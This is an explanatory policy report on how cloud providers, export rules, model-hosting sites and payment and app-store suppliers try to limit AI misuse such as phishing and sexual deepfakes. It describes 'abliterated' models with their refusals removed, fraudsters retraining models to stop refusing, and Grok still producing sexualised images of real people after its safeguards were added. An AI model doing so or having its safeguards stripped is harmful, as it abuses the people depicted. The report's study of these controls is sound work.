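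**Foreign clouds** are a more serious problem. If only American companies carry out checks, customers who dislike the checks can use a foreign provider. Egan and Heim answered that American companies owned most of the world's large data centres, and that the United States could persuade other countries to adopt similar rules, if necessary by threatening to withhold chips. That might work for clusters of thousands of the best chips, but it would do little about someone who needs two chip-days, because any small host with a suitable machine could provide them.

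Customers who keep valuable models and data on rented machines worry about privacy. Both proposals try to limit the intrusion by using billing records and applying only to a few companies. These limits protect everyone else's privacy, but they also prevent the schemes from detecting everyday misuse, because a provider would have to examine the content of much smaller jobs to find it.

When people train or run AI on **hardware they own**, no cloud company is involved. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to technology companies that train models in their own data centres, so that a company couldn't avoid them by calling the work internal. Governments could enforce this for a handful of giant facilities, which are hard to hide, but not for everyone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine.

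### Monitoring models while they run

Computing thresholds have also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers and users can improve a model's results after training, for instance by running it for longer on each problem or giving it better tools. In one of its examples, a model with only 4 billion parameters matched o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI, by combining many attempts at an answer.

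An abuser can therefore get more out of a freely available model by spending more on running it. Goemans and colleagues recommend overseeing the cloud services where models run, as well as testing the models before release. More computing per task would leave a larger trace in a provider's billing records, but the examples above suggest that even a thousandfold increase would look like ordinary business use.

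Ansari's review of ways to govern models in use is more specific about what providers can do. It covers 20 methods, 15 of which rely on technology that major companies already use commercially. Ansari rated how ready each method was, and a second person who rated seven of them gave the same rating to five.

How ready the methods are depends on who is trying to cheat. They work best when the company running the model cooperates and the person misusing it has low or moderate skill. None was adequate when a government ran the model and wanted to evade oversight. Someone who can retrain a model can remove the safeguards inside it, although controls that the hosting company applies from outside may still work.

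Cloud companies that run uploaded models are better placed to detect misuse than those that only rent out bare servers. A fraudster could train a model to stop refusing, but a separate filter on the provider's own systems would still check the requests. The provider would need the right to inspect them, and many customers would object. The fraudster could also rent a bare server instead, where the provider has no filter.

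### When cloud companies have acted

The clearest public case is Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139, the group that used stolen Azure keys. Microsoft was selling access to a ready-made model, so it had much more information than a company that only rents out servers.

Comparable cases involving bare servers are hard to find. They may be rare, or cloud companies may close the accounts for ordinary fraud without discovering that the customer was running a model. A provider that can't see content must rely largely on complaints. If a victim or a security firm reports the internet address of an attacking server, the provider can match it to a customer and close the account. McColo's suppliers also acted only after outsiders showed them what was happening.

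Closing a cloud account disrupts a large job more than a small one. A phisher who loses a rented chip halfway through the two-day job has wasted about $70 and needs a new account, perhaps opened with a stolen card. A developer who loses 60,000 connected chips may wait months for replacements or find no supplier. Cloud providers can therefore delay or prevent the training of the largest models, but their power to stop most other misuse is closer to that of an ordinary web host.

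### What the law requires in December 2026

In early 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer. The rule would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained very large models. It would have let the government order them to restrict customers, or whole countries, with a record of using American servers for cyberattacks.

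Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, this rule would have required identity checks for rentals of any size. It would have covered a foreign phisher renting a single chip, but not an American phisher. Critics cited by Heim and colleagues said the rule would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. The first criticism is plausible because criminals have already beaten identity checks at financial exchanges, and those who fail a check can rent from a host outside the United States.

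The proposal drew on two presidential orders. Donald Trump issued the first in January 2021 to combat cyberattacks launched from rented servers. Joe Biden issued the second, Executive Order 14110, which contained the 10²⁶ threshold, in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that many rules made under that order remained in place until the agencies withdrew them. But the identity rule was only a proposal, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have made it final, so American cloud companies seem to have no general duty to identify their customers.

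Congress has been more interested in China's use of American chips. A bill introduced in July 2023, which did not become law, would have prohibited remote access to restricted chips for users in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban because it would drive customers away from American companies, encourage China to build its own supply, and remove the ability to watch how Chinese companies used the chips.

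The government has since restricted remote access through export controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule aims to stop such companies from using American chips to train advanced models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to one of these data centres now needs a licence. Data centres, chip factories and exporters have to investigate who owns their customers.

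Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that the limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' maximum speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked closely enough to work as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a large customer's work between sites. Those already above the limit have 90 days from the rule's start to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. The government is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

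The new limit is far stricter than the old training threshold. At Heim and colleagues' rate, 760 H100s would need more than 19 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but they could produce about 390 million of the phishing exchanges in a day. The rule also depends on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered, so it doesn't apply to a fraud gang based elsewhere.

Enforcing the rule will be difficult. Avellar and Grunewald, who wrote before it appeared, rated independent audits of how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer as moderately effective. No one yet uses such audits to enforce export controls. They also describe a 2026 indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling servers to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. A data centre that conceals its customers would have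 to falsify electronic records instead, which might be even harder for an auditor to detect.

EU law puts most AI duties on developers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, but about 280,000 times the size of the phishing job. Britain relies on voluntary testing agreements with developers.

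Cloud companies have some older duties over content. Heim and colleagues point to laws that oblige providers to report child sexual abuse material, and to European legislation on terrorist content. These duties apply whether or not a customer used AI, and they concern material that is illegal in itself. A phishing message written by a model on a rented server, however, usually looks like an ordinary email until someone complains.

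## Can sites that host open-weight models limit their misuse?

Someone who rents a server or owns a suitable computer still needs a model to run on it, and usually downloads one from a hosting site such as Hugging Face or, for image models, Civitai. These sites can refuse to publish a file, but they can't recall copies that users have already downloaded. In 2025 Civitai deleted tens of thousands of models that imitated real people, and within two months volunteers had put at least 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The deletions probably made such models harder to find, but nobody has measured whether people made fewer abusive images as a result.

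### What a hosting site controls

A hosting site gives each model a page, helps users find it and supplies the file. Some sites also run models on their own or rented machines, so visitors don't have to install anything.

| Service | What the site can do | After someone has copied the file |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Reject the upload or demand proof of consent | The copy's owner can list it elsewhere |
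| Search | Hide the model | Another site can publish an index |
| Download | Delete the file | The copy still works |
| Running the model | Check every request and result, or switch the model off | The site has no control over copies on other machines |

A site that runs a model can monitor its users much as an API provider does. Civitai's online image generator, for example, passed users' requests to OctoML, which generated the images on Amazon's servers. Both companies introduced new measures against abuse after an investigation by journalists, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

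Hugging Face has 1.5 million "Spaces", pages where visitors can run a model in their browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined the code of the most popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% had code to check the output, and none checked users' requests. The code would not show a filter that Hugging Face applied from outside. But seven of the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces complied with a simple request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture.

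Bouchaud and Semenzin also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different requests. Of these, 61% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in an uploaded photograph, although the Spaces did not advertise that use.

The researchers had a language model read the Spaces' code, and Hugging Face could do the same before a Space goes public. In a July 2026 letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company what review it carried out at that stage.

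### Why small add-on files depend on being found

A general image model, such as Stable Diffusion, can draw almost anything but may not reproduce a particular person's face. A small add-on file can teach it that face. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and stores a correction to some of its tables of numbers. If W is one of these tables, the adapted model uses

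W + B × A,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which makes a million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they hold 16,000 numbers between them, or 1.6% as many. Such a file is quick to train and easy to share. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found guides that promised a likeness of anyone from as few as 20 photographs, with about 15 minutes of training on a consumer computer.

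Deleting a popular general model from one site achieves little, because many honest people use it, copies are widely available, and someone who can't get it can use a similar model instead. By contrast, a likeness file is useful only to people who want pictures of a particular person. A file for somebody else won't work, so they have to find the right one, usually by searching for a name, or make their own.

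Most users seem to have relied on models made by others. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 people who had uploaded likeness models to Civitai and 14.9 million downloads of those models, about 430 per model. If users can no longer find these models by searching for a name, the uploaders can still make their own, but many downloaders may not know how.

Newer tools weaken this dependence because they can work from a single photograph. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, in early 2026. About 56% showed people who were not celebrities, for whom ready-made likeness files are rare. SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion with many celebrity add-ons, produced 36% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18% of those showing other people. Restricting likeness files therefore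 protects actresses and influencers more than it protects classmates and colleagues.

### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Civitai was the main public source of likeness models. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024, including nearly 2,400 that appeared in December. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used a different label and counted 33,804, or 15% of the site's add-on files. Hawkins and colleagues also looked more closely at two families of models and identified 1,884 likeness models on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. About 96% of these models imitated women.

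These figures describe supply. Hawkins and colleagues could not count the images that people made after downloading a model, or the files they exchanged privately. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one person may never use a file and another may make thousands of pictures with it.

Civitai already prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, but the rule applied only to what appeared on its site, so an uploader could advertise a likeness model with fully clothed examples. Civitai also hosted add-ons for particular sex acts. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how users downloaded a likeness model and a sex-act add-on and combined them on their own computers or on rented servers, where Civitai's rules had no effect.

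Payment companies forced Civitai to ban several kinds of extreme content, stop uploaders from earning money with likeness models, and make those models harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai's card processor dropped it anyway. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that from 23 May 2025, users could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by card.

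Civitai's *Policy Update* (22 May 2025) announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, including innocent ones. Civitai called this a condition for continuing talks with new payment partners. It also mentioned new laws, including the US Take It Down Act, which makes platforms liable for sexual deepfakes.

The payment companies had this much power over Civitai because it was an ordinary business that needed to charge its customers. They would have had far less power over the uploaders. Hawkins and colleagues found that tips for all the likeness models on Civitai totaled about $1,500, although some uploaders may have earned more on other sites.

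### Where the deleted models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. This fits the earlier counts, since five more months at December's rate would have brought the total to about 46,000.

At first the ban caused trouble for people who used these models. One prolific maker of nonconsensual images complained in a Telegram channel that the removal affected them. Volunteers on Discord had begun archiving the site's models earlier in May, but Civitai made many of the models inaccessible sooner than the volunteers expected. One volunteer told Maiberg that "many thousands" could no longer be saved.

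404 Media (2025) reported that other uploaders moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art. By July payment companies were also pressing Tensor.Art, which "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Pressure on several sites at once leaves uploaders fewer convenient places to go, which those fighting counterfeiters rarely achieved with domain names.

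The volunteers put their copies on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so a search there for a celebrity's name would not find them. They also built a separate website where users could enter a model's old name or address and get a link to the new copy. Someone wrote software to upload the files in batches.

Three later measurements give an idea of how many deleted models survived, but each answers a different question.

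| Measurement | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media, July 2025 | At least 50,000 likeness models deleted by Civitai | Over 5,000 were on Hugging Face (about 10%) |
| Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | 8,318 harmful image models listed by an archive site | Civitai had removed 997 (12%) |
| Cui and colleagues, early 2026 | About 1,430 sexual models that 4chan users shared through an archive | The original site had deleted 63% at least once |

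The second row comes from *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of image models on eight sites. Only 404 Media started with a list of deleted models, which is how to find a survival rate. Its 10% is a minimum, because copies may also exist on other sites and on private computers. Cui and colleagues started with links that people were actively sharing, and people have most reason to share an archive link when the original is gone. Their figure shows that users of that board could still get many deleted models, but it is weak evidence of what happens to deleted models in general.

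None of these studies compares the number of abusive images before and after the ban. Cui and colleagues could have supplied the data from after the ban, but nobody collected the same data from the board in early 2025. The ban clearly reduced what Civitai offered and destroyed the only public copy of some files, but its effect on victims is unknown.

Wang and colleagues also found that archiving began before the ban on likenesses. Nearly half of the harmful models that appeared on the eight sites in April 2025 were copies that reached the archive site on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content. Uploaders kept using Civitai, adding 451 new harmful models there in April and 446 in May. The archive had mostly gained spare copies, which would matter if Civitai later deleted the originals.

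### How the sites enforce their rules

Wang and colleagues counted 23,947 models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. Three-quarters offered sexual content, which some sites permit, and over a third copied characters or other protected works. Only 935 imitated real people, far below the earlier counts for Civitai, but the researchers searched for general terms such as "nudify", so they would have missed a file that carried only a person's name.

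All seven sites with published rules now prohibit or restrict models that imitate real people. Civitai's ban is the broadest, but it can also block legitimate uses. Two of the deleted models imitated Vladimir Putin, and someone might have used them for satire.

Hugging Face bans sexual content created without consent, but it is less clear whether it bans likeness models with no stated sexual purpose. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a rule against publishing content without the consent of the people it represents, and concluded that likeness models probably broke it. 404 Media read the policy some months later and found nothing that explicitly forbade them. Hugging Face has since changed its terms to limit misuse of hosted models, after warnings about harm to young Australians, according to Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action*.

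In practice Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report violations. In July 2025 the news site Transformer sent it links to models for making sexual images of real people, including models of an actress as a teenager. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the company removed some models but left others up, and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded the most. A Hugging Face spokesperson said its team was always working to identify prohibited content and asked people to report it.

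Reports don't work well when people can't tell what a file does. Wang and colleagues traced some of the archive's links to 942 collections of files on Hugging Face. About 80% had no description or an empty one, and only 12% carried the site's warning label for adult content.

Hugging Face could find many of these files without waiting for reports. Only 424 accounts had uploaded the 942 collections, so closing a few hundred accounts would remove much of the archive's storage. The uploaders could open new accounts, and some already keep spare copies (two of the collections contained the same 9,982 files). But after each closure they would have to upload everything again and repair the archive's links.

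Hosting sites could also share the fingerprints of files they have removed, as Wang and colleagues recommend. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents. 404 Media found the copies on Hugging Face partly by using fingerprints that Civitai had published, and Hugging Face could run the same check on every upload. A simple program could defeat this check, because changing a single character in a file changes its fingerprint. The check would therefore mainly catch people who upload files unaltered.

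Checking a model before publication is more valuable than removing it afterwards, because nobody has copied it yet. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child sexual abuse images. Hawkins and colleagues found thousands of models there for photorealistic pictures of adult women, but none for photorealistic pictures of minors. The difference suggests that a determined site can keep a category of model off at least its public pages.

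Storage alone is a weak chokepoint because the files are easy to keep elsewhere. If a likeness file takes up 200 megabytes, a one-terabyte hard drive can hold 5,000 of them. The searchable index is harder to replace because users have to be able to find it, but its operators can move it to another host or domain name, as counterfeiters did with their shops.

GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, plays a smaller part. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 projects there that used the models in their study, but only six contained model files. Most of the projects were general tools for making images or training models. Fifteen had an openly harmful purpose, such as running fake social media personalities. GitHub could remove those fifteen with little effect on honest users, but removing the general tools would affect everyone who works with image models.

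Some of the same models are available through companies that run them for customers. One such company, Runware, offered 3,928 of them. Unlike an archive, Runware can filter the pictures it generates. It also depends on paying customers, so it has more to lose if a payment company or regulator complains.

### Who runs downloaded models?

Abusers who run a model on their own computers leave no record with a provider, so the evidence usually comes from their output or from careless remarks elsewhere.

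The 4chan images are the best evidence from model output. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to identify the model behind each one. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42% of the fully synthetic images, and Wan, a video model whose files are also public, accounted for 67% of the videos. The detector may have misidentified some of them, and it can't distinguish a model run at home from one run by a paid website. The figures therefore show how much abusers depend on open-weight models, but not how many of them downloaded one.

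The clearest account from inside a government operation comes from the user linked to Chinese law enforcement whom OpenAI banned after ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user also asked ChatGPT to edit reports on colleagues' wider work. One report claimed that teams in the province had tried the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, as well as YOLOv8, which recognises objects in pictures. The teams apparently used locally run models to monitor and profile people, translate, and write posts.

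OpenAI could not confirm these claims, and an official may exaggerate in a report to superiors. But some of the online activity described in the reports took place. OpenAI had also earlier caught other users in China who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

Having their own models did not make the propagandists persuasive. According to one report, a unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts received over 300 shares or comments. The operation depended much more on its staff, which the user put at 300 in one province, and on thousands of fake accounts than on its models.

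There is better evidence that hackers can get models without safeguards than that they use them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. A common label is "abliterated", which means that the model has been altered to stop it refusing requests. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November.

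Security testers have good reasons to want such a model, because the standard commercial models often refuse their requests, but their downloads look the same as a criminal's. Hugging Face can more easily justify removing a model that its uploader advertises for attacks, though the uploader can then publish the same file with a blander description.

### How long does an API provider's refusal delay an abuser?

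The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, went further in November 2026 and called open-weight models "almost as good as frontier models", according to Stokel-Walker. CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, so Kurtz has a commercial reason to stress the danger. The gap also varies by task, and a model that does well on general tests may be much weaker at hacking.

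For someone able to run a downloaded model, the remaining delay is roughly

(gap between open and closed models − time since closed models gained the ability) + set-up time,

where the part in brackets can't fall below zero. Suppose the gap is six months and setting up takes a week. A closed model that gained a new hacking skill last month gives its developer about five months in which refusals can keep that skill from attackers. If closed models have had the skill for a year, refusing delays the attacker by only a week.

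Open-weight models have been able to write phishing messages, fake reviews and simple propaganda for years. An API provider that refuses to write them inconveniences people who don't know how to run a model, but barely hinders a capable fraudster. With the newest hacking abilities, the five months before open-weight models catch up are long enough for software companies to find and repair many flaws using the same model, provided that they get access to it first. This is the strongest argument for giving verified defenders early access.

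The delay ends permanently once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, because no site can recall it. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore has more influence over the delay than any site that hosts it.

Hosting sites mainly affect how long it takes someone to start misusing a model. Someone who finds a model with its safeguards already removed can start the same day. If sites didn't host such models, that person would have to learn how to alter one or find somebody willing to share a copy. That could stop a casual abuser, but it would hardly slow a government team with its own engineers or a criminal group that already has the file.

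## Have service providers managed to cut off nudify apps and deepfake sites?

Like the spam pharmacies, nudify apps need many suppliers to reach and charge their customers, and some of those suppliers have refused to help. One provider's withdrawal apparently ended the best-known site for sexual deepfakes (AI-made images or videos of real people), and the app stores and the social network X have introduced their own limits. Abuse became harder to find, or less common, on several of the services that acted, but no published measurement shows a fall in the total amount of abuse.

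### From an advertisement to a finished picture

In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 nudify websites as a customer would see them in July 2024, without uploading anyone's photograph. Nineteen specialised in images of women. Most charged by subscription or credits, and the cheapest plans averaged 31 cents an image. Half the sites said somewhere that users needed the consent of the person in the photograph, but none checked.

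A customer may first hear of a site from an affiliate, who earns a share of each sale. Eight of the 20 sites had affiliate schemes, and the six that disclosed their rates paid 25 to 50%, close to what spammers earned from pharmacies. The site registers its domain name with an ordinary registrar. It often uses a delivery network such as Cloudflare, which passes traffic between visitors and the site's own server and protects that server from attack. The customer signs in, often with a Google account, and buys credits.

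The site then runs the photograph through an image model. Many operators build on open-weight models, but a newcomer can rent a model instead. Five of the 20 sites rented out their own models to other sellers for $20 to $299. Closing one of these five could therefore disrupt several other sites at once, although nobody has published a count of the sites that depend on them.

A larger survey, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), describes the business behind one of the busiest sites. The company is registered in Belize and in England, where its addresses include a home in Norwich, and its terms of service are governed by Estonian law. One entity collects customers' money and another provides the service, so a bank that closes the first entity's account does not take down the second's website or model.

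Unlike spam pharmacies, nudify apps and deepfake sites hurt the people shown in the fake images. Gibson and colleagues cite research in which victims of image-based abuse described it as a violation of their bodies. A woman can also lose a job because fake sexual images of her appear in search results. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos cites a Spanish survey in which one in five young people said they had been the target of a deepfake nude as minors.

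Enforcement against nudify apps and deepfake sites is harder because monitoring payment disputes will probably miss the seller, as with fake handbags, and the victim may not know which site made the picture. Brand owners could afford to make test purchases month after month, but a schoolgirl who has been targeted can't, so a regulator or charity would have to make them for her.

### How large is the trade?

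Researchers have counted different sets of sites, and some count visits while others count visitors.

| Sites counted | Period | Traffic per month |
|---|---|---|
| 34 providers, counted by Graphika | One month in 2023 | Over 24 million visitors |
| 10 leading sites, counted by Indicator | October 2025 | Over 10 million visits |
| 181 sites, counted by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to March 2026 | 40.1 million visitors |
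| The 10 busiest of those 181 | December 2025 to February 2026 | About 54 million visits |
| 10 leading sites, counted by Agora | October 2026 | Over 38 million visits |

The first row comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's summary of work by Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. The second comes from Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). The last comes from an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

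The three counts of ten sites (10 million, 54 million and 38 million) should not be read as a trend. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue included face-swapping and general image-editing tools that lacked safeguards, which would make its total larger. Only Indicator made a like-for-like comparison, finding that visits to its ten sites had risen 4% in six months.

Revenue is harder to estimate because the sellers publish no accounts. One site tells prospective affiliates that it has paid out more than $2.6 million in commissions, at up to 40% of sales. If that is true, affiliates alone have brought in at least

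$2.6 million ÷ 0.40 = $6.5 million.

The site's operators have an obvious reason to exaggerate, and the figure covers an unknown period. But even a fraction of it would pay for many replacement domain names.

### Which suppliers would be hard to replace?

Lakatos reviewed 85 sites for Indicator in 2025, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue scanned 181 in March 2026. Both found that many of the sites relied on a few large companies.

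| Supplier | Gibson and colleagues (20 sites) | Lakatos (85 sites) | Institute for Strategic Dialogue (181 sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon or Cloudflare, for hosting or delivery | – | 62 (73%) | – |
| Cloudflare alone | – | – | 104 (57%) |
| Vercel, for hosting | – | – | 28 (15%) |
| Google sign-in | 12 (60%) | 53 (62%) | – |
| Namecheap, for domain names | – | – | 65 (36%) |

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue argues that action by Cloudflare, Namecheap or Google could disrupt a large part of the trade, but it expects operators to switch providers quickly unless the companies coordinate. The history of spam supports that expectation. Even a site that can't find another content delivery network can run without one, though it risks someone flooding its server with traffic.

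Many operators also have spare domains, so a customer who finds one site down may only have to try another. A closer look at 28 of the busier sites found at least 12 groups of domains that each seemed to share an operator.

Google could withdraw its sign-in service from every nudify site it identifies. The sites could ask for an email address instead, as many already do. Four of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined let users start making images without logging in. Withdrawing the service would therefore harm each site only slightly, but it would also take little effort, since one company could act against more than half the sites in both samples.

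Cutting off payments is more promising, but harder to measure. Gibson and colleagues found that eight of their 20 sites accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards. Sixteen or 17 accepted cryptocurrency (the study gives both figures), and five of those accepted only cryptocurrency. So a nudify site can at least stay open without card payments, which few pharmacies managed in 2012.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's software found the names of Square, Stripe and PayPal on dozens of sites, but nobody tested whether the sites could take payments through them. When researchers went through the payment pages by hand, some "pay by card" buttons led to a company that sells cryptocurrency, so the buyer fills in a familiar card form and the site receives cryptocurrency.

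This arrangement weakens the test purchases that worked against counterfeit software. A test purchase would lead to the cryptocurrency seller's merchant account, and the seller's bank might see only a purchase of cryptocurrency. The arrangement also lets customers avoid the unfamiliar payment methods that made pharmacies lose so many sales.

The companies that convert card payments might be a chokepoint. Lakatos found that some sites took card payments through Coinbase, Mercuryo, PayPal or Telegram, sometimes through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. If only a few such companies will serve nudify sites, and all of them stopped, the sites could lose many casual customers. No one has tested this, and one site with over a million visitors a month has already prepared for it by recruiting people to receive customers' money in their personal payment accounts and pass it on, much as phishers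 recruit money mules.

Gibson and colleagues also recommend putting pressure on payment companies. They write that tracing payments to three banks allowed researchers to bring a spam network "to a halt". That is too optimistic, because most of the pharmacy programmes that lost a bank found another.

### Where did MrDeepFakes' users go?

MrDeepFakes was a site where people shared and commissioned sexual deepfakes. It opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum, and had over 650,000 users by the end, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). It shut down on 5 May 2025, saying a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The provider may have been reacting to the vote, but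 nobody has confirmed this.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for the effects on 4chan and two other forums, which they call Website A and Website B. They needed to know how much people would have posted if nothing had happened. For each forum, they combined sections devoted to other pornography into a "synthetic control", choosing weights so that the combination followed the deepfake section closely before the vote. Afterwards, the estimated effect in each week was

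posts in the deepfake section − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …),

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on are never negative and add up to 1.

They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if that section had been the one affected. If the deepfake section departed from its prediction more than any other section did, the departure was less likely to be due to chance.

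| Section | Average weekly difference in posts | Rank of the departure |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The 4chan section is a general board for requests, but 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for sexual deepfakes. Most of these requests seemed to concern private individuals, such as classmates, colleagues and partners.

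Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. Their results make a large overall fall unlikely, but they are weaker evidence of movement, partly because the study did not follow individual users from MrDeepFakes to the other forums. MrDeepFakes had also recorded only about 48,700 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Even if it was several times busier near the end, its users could hardly account for the increase on Website A by posting at their old rate, let alone the increase on 4chan.

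Growth in AI image-making could explain more of the increase. The comparison sections contained mostly ordinary pornography, so a better or cheaper AI tool would have raised posting in the deepfake sections without affecting the prediction. The timing also suggests other possible causes. Website A's increase began in mid-March, around a British deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content, and 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April.

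The closure ended one large community and removed its public collection of videos. Posting rose at three other places, and no one measured total activity.

### Lawsuits, advertisements and app stores

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, according to the city attorney's office. No published study tracked where their customers went. Indicator found that one surviving service had almost two million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average for the winter and spring. It may have picked up customers from closed competitors, but traffic counts can't confirm that.

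In June 2025, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the nudify app CrushAI to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms that year. At least 9,156 of them, for 11 different tools, ran after 10 September, three months into the lawsuit. The suit may have stopped CrushAI from advertising, but its competitors continued to advertise. The suit's effect on the number of images people made is unknown.

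Advertising may matter less than it appears from these numbers. Display advertisements brought in 2.7% of the 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey, and social media brought in 3.6%. Search engines brought in 25%, and over half the visits were direct, for example from people typing the address. Some of those direct visitors probably first learned of the site from an advertisement, so removing all the advertisements would eventually reduce traffic by more than 2.7%. But search engines look like the more valuable target, since they bring in about nine times as many visits as display advertisements.

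App stores are a more promising chokepoint, because Apple and Google review the apps they offer and most people install apps only from their stores. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that investigators had identified over 100 nudify apps in the two stores. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still easily find such apps with common search terms. In June, the same searches no longer showed them.

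Whatever the two companies did evidently worked, at least for those search terms. The institute didn't count downloads, so it is unclear how many people lost access. Phone users could also open a website in their browser, and the leading sites still had tens of millions of visits that October. Some services run as automated accounts inside the messaging app Telegram. Users can pay for these with Telegram's own currency, which they buy through Apple's or Google's store, so both stores still process some of the money.

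### What happened after X limited Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, works inside X. It gained image editing in December 2025, and users began publicly replying to women's photographs with requests to undress them. The results were public too. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made millions of sexualised images of real people in the following weeks.

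Here the company that ran the model also ran the site where people shared its images, so it could refuse requests, delete images and ban accounts itself. On 9 January 2026 it restricted image editing to paying users, and on 14 January it added safeguards against edits that undress people.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found over 428,000 posts between November and the end of March asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most appeared between late December and 11 January. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. The limits may not have caused all of this fall. Press coverage peaked at the same time as the requests, and some users may have lost interest.

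Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still producing such images, although the institute's researchers, who had checked less carefully, had the impression that it had stopped. Fontana's team sampled about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. A model and then a human reviewer examined 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of these (3.05%), Grok had supplied a sexualised image of a real person at a user's request. The share was 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves.

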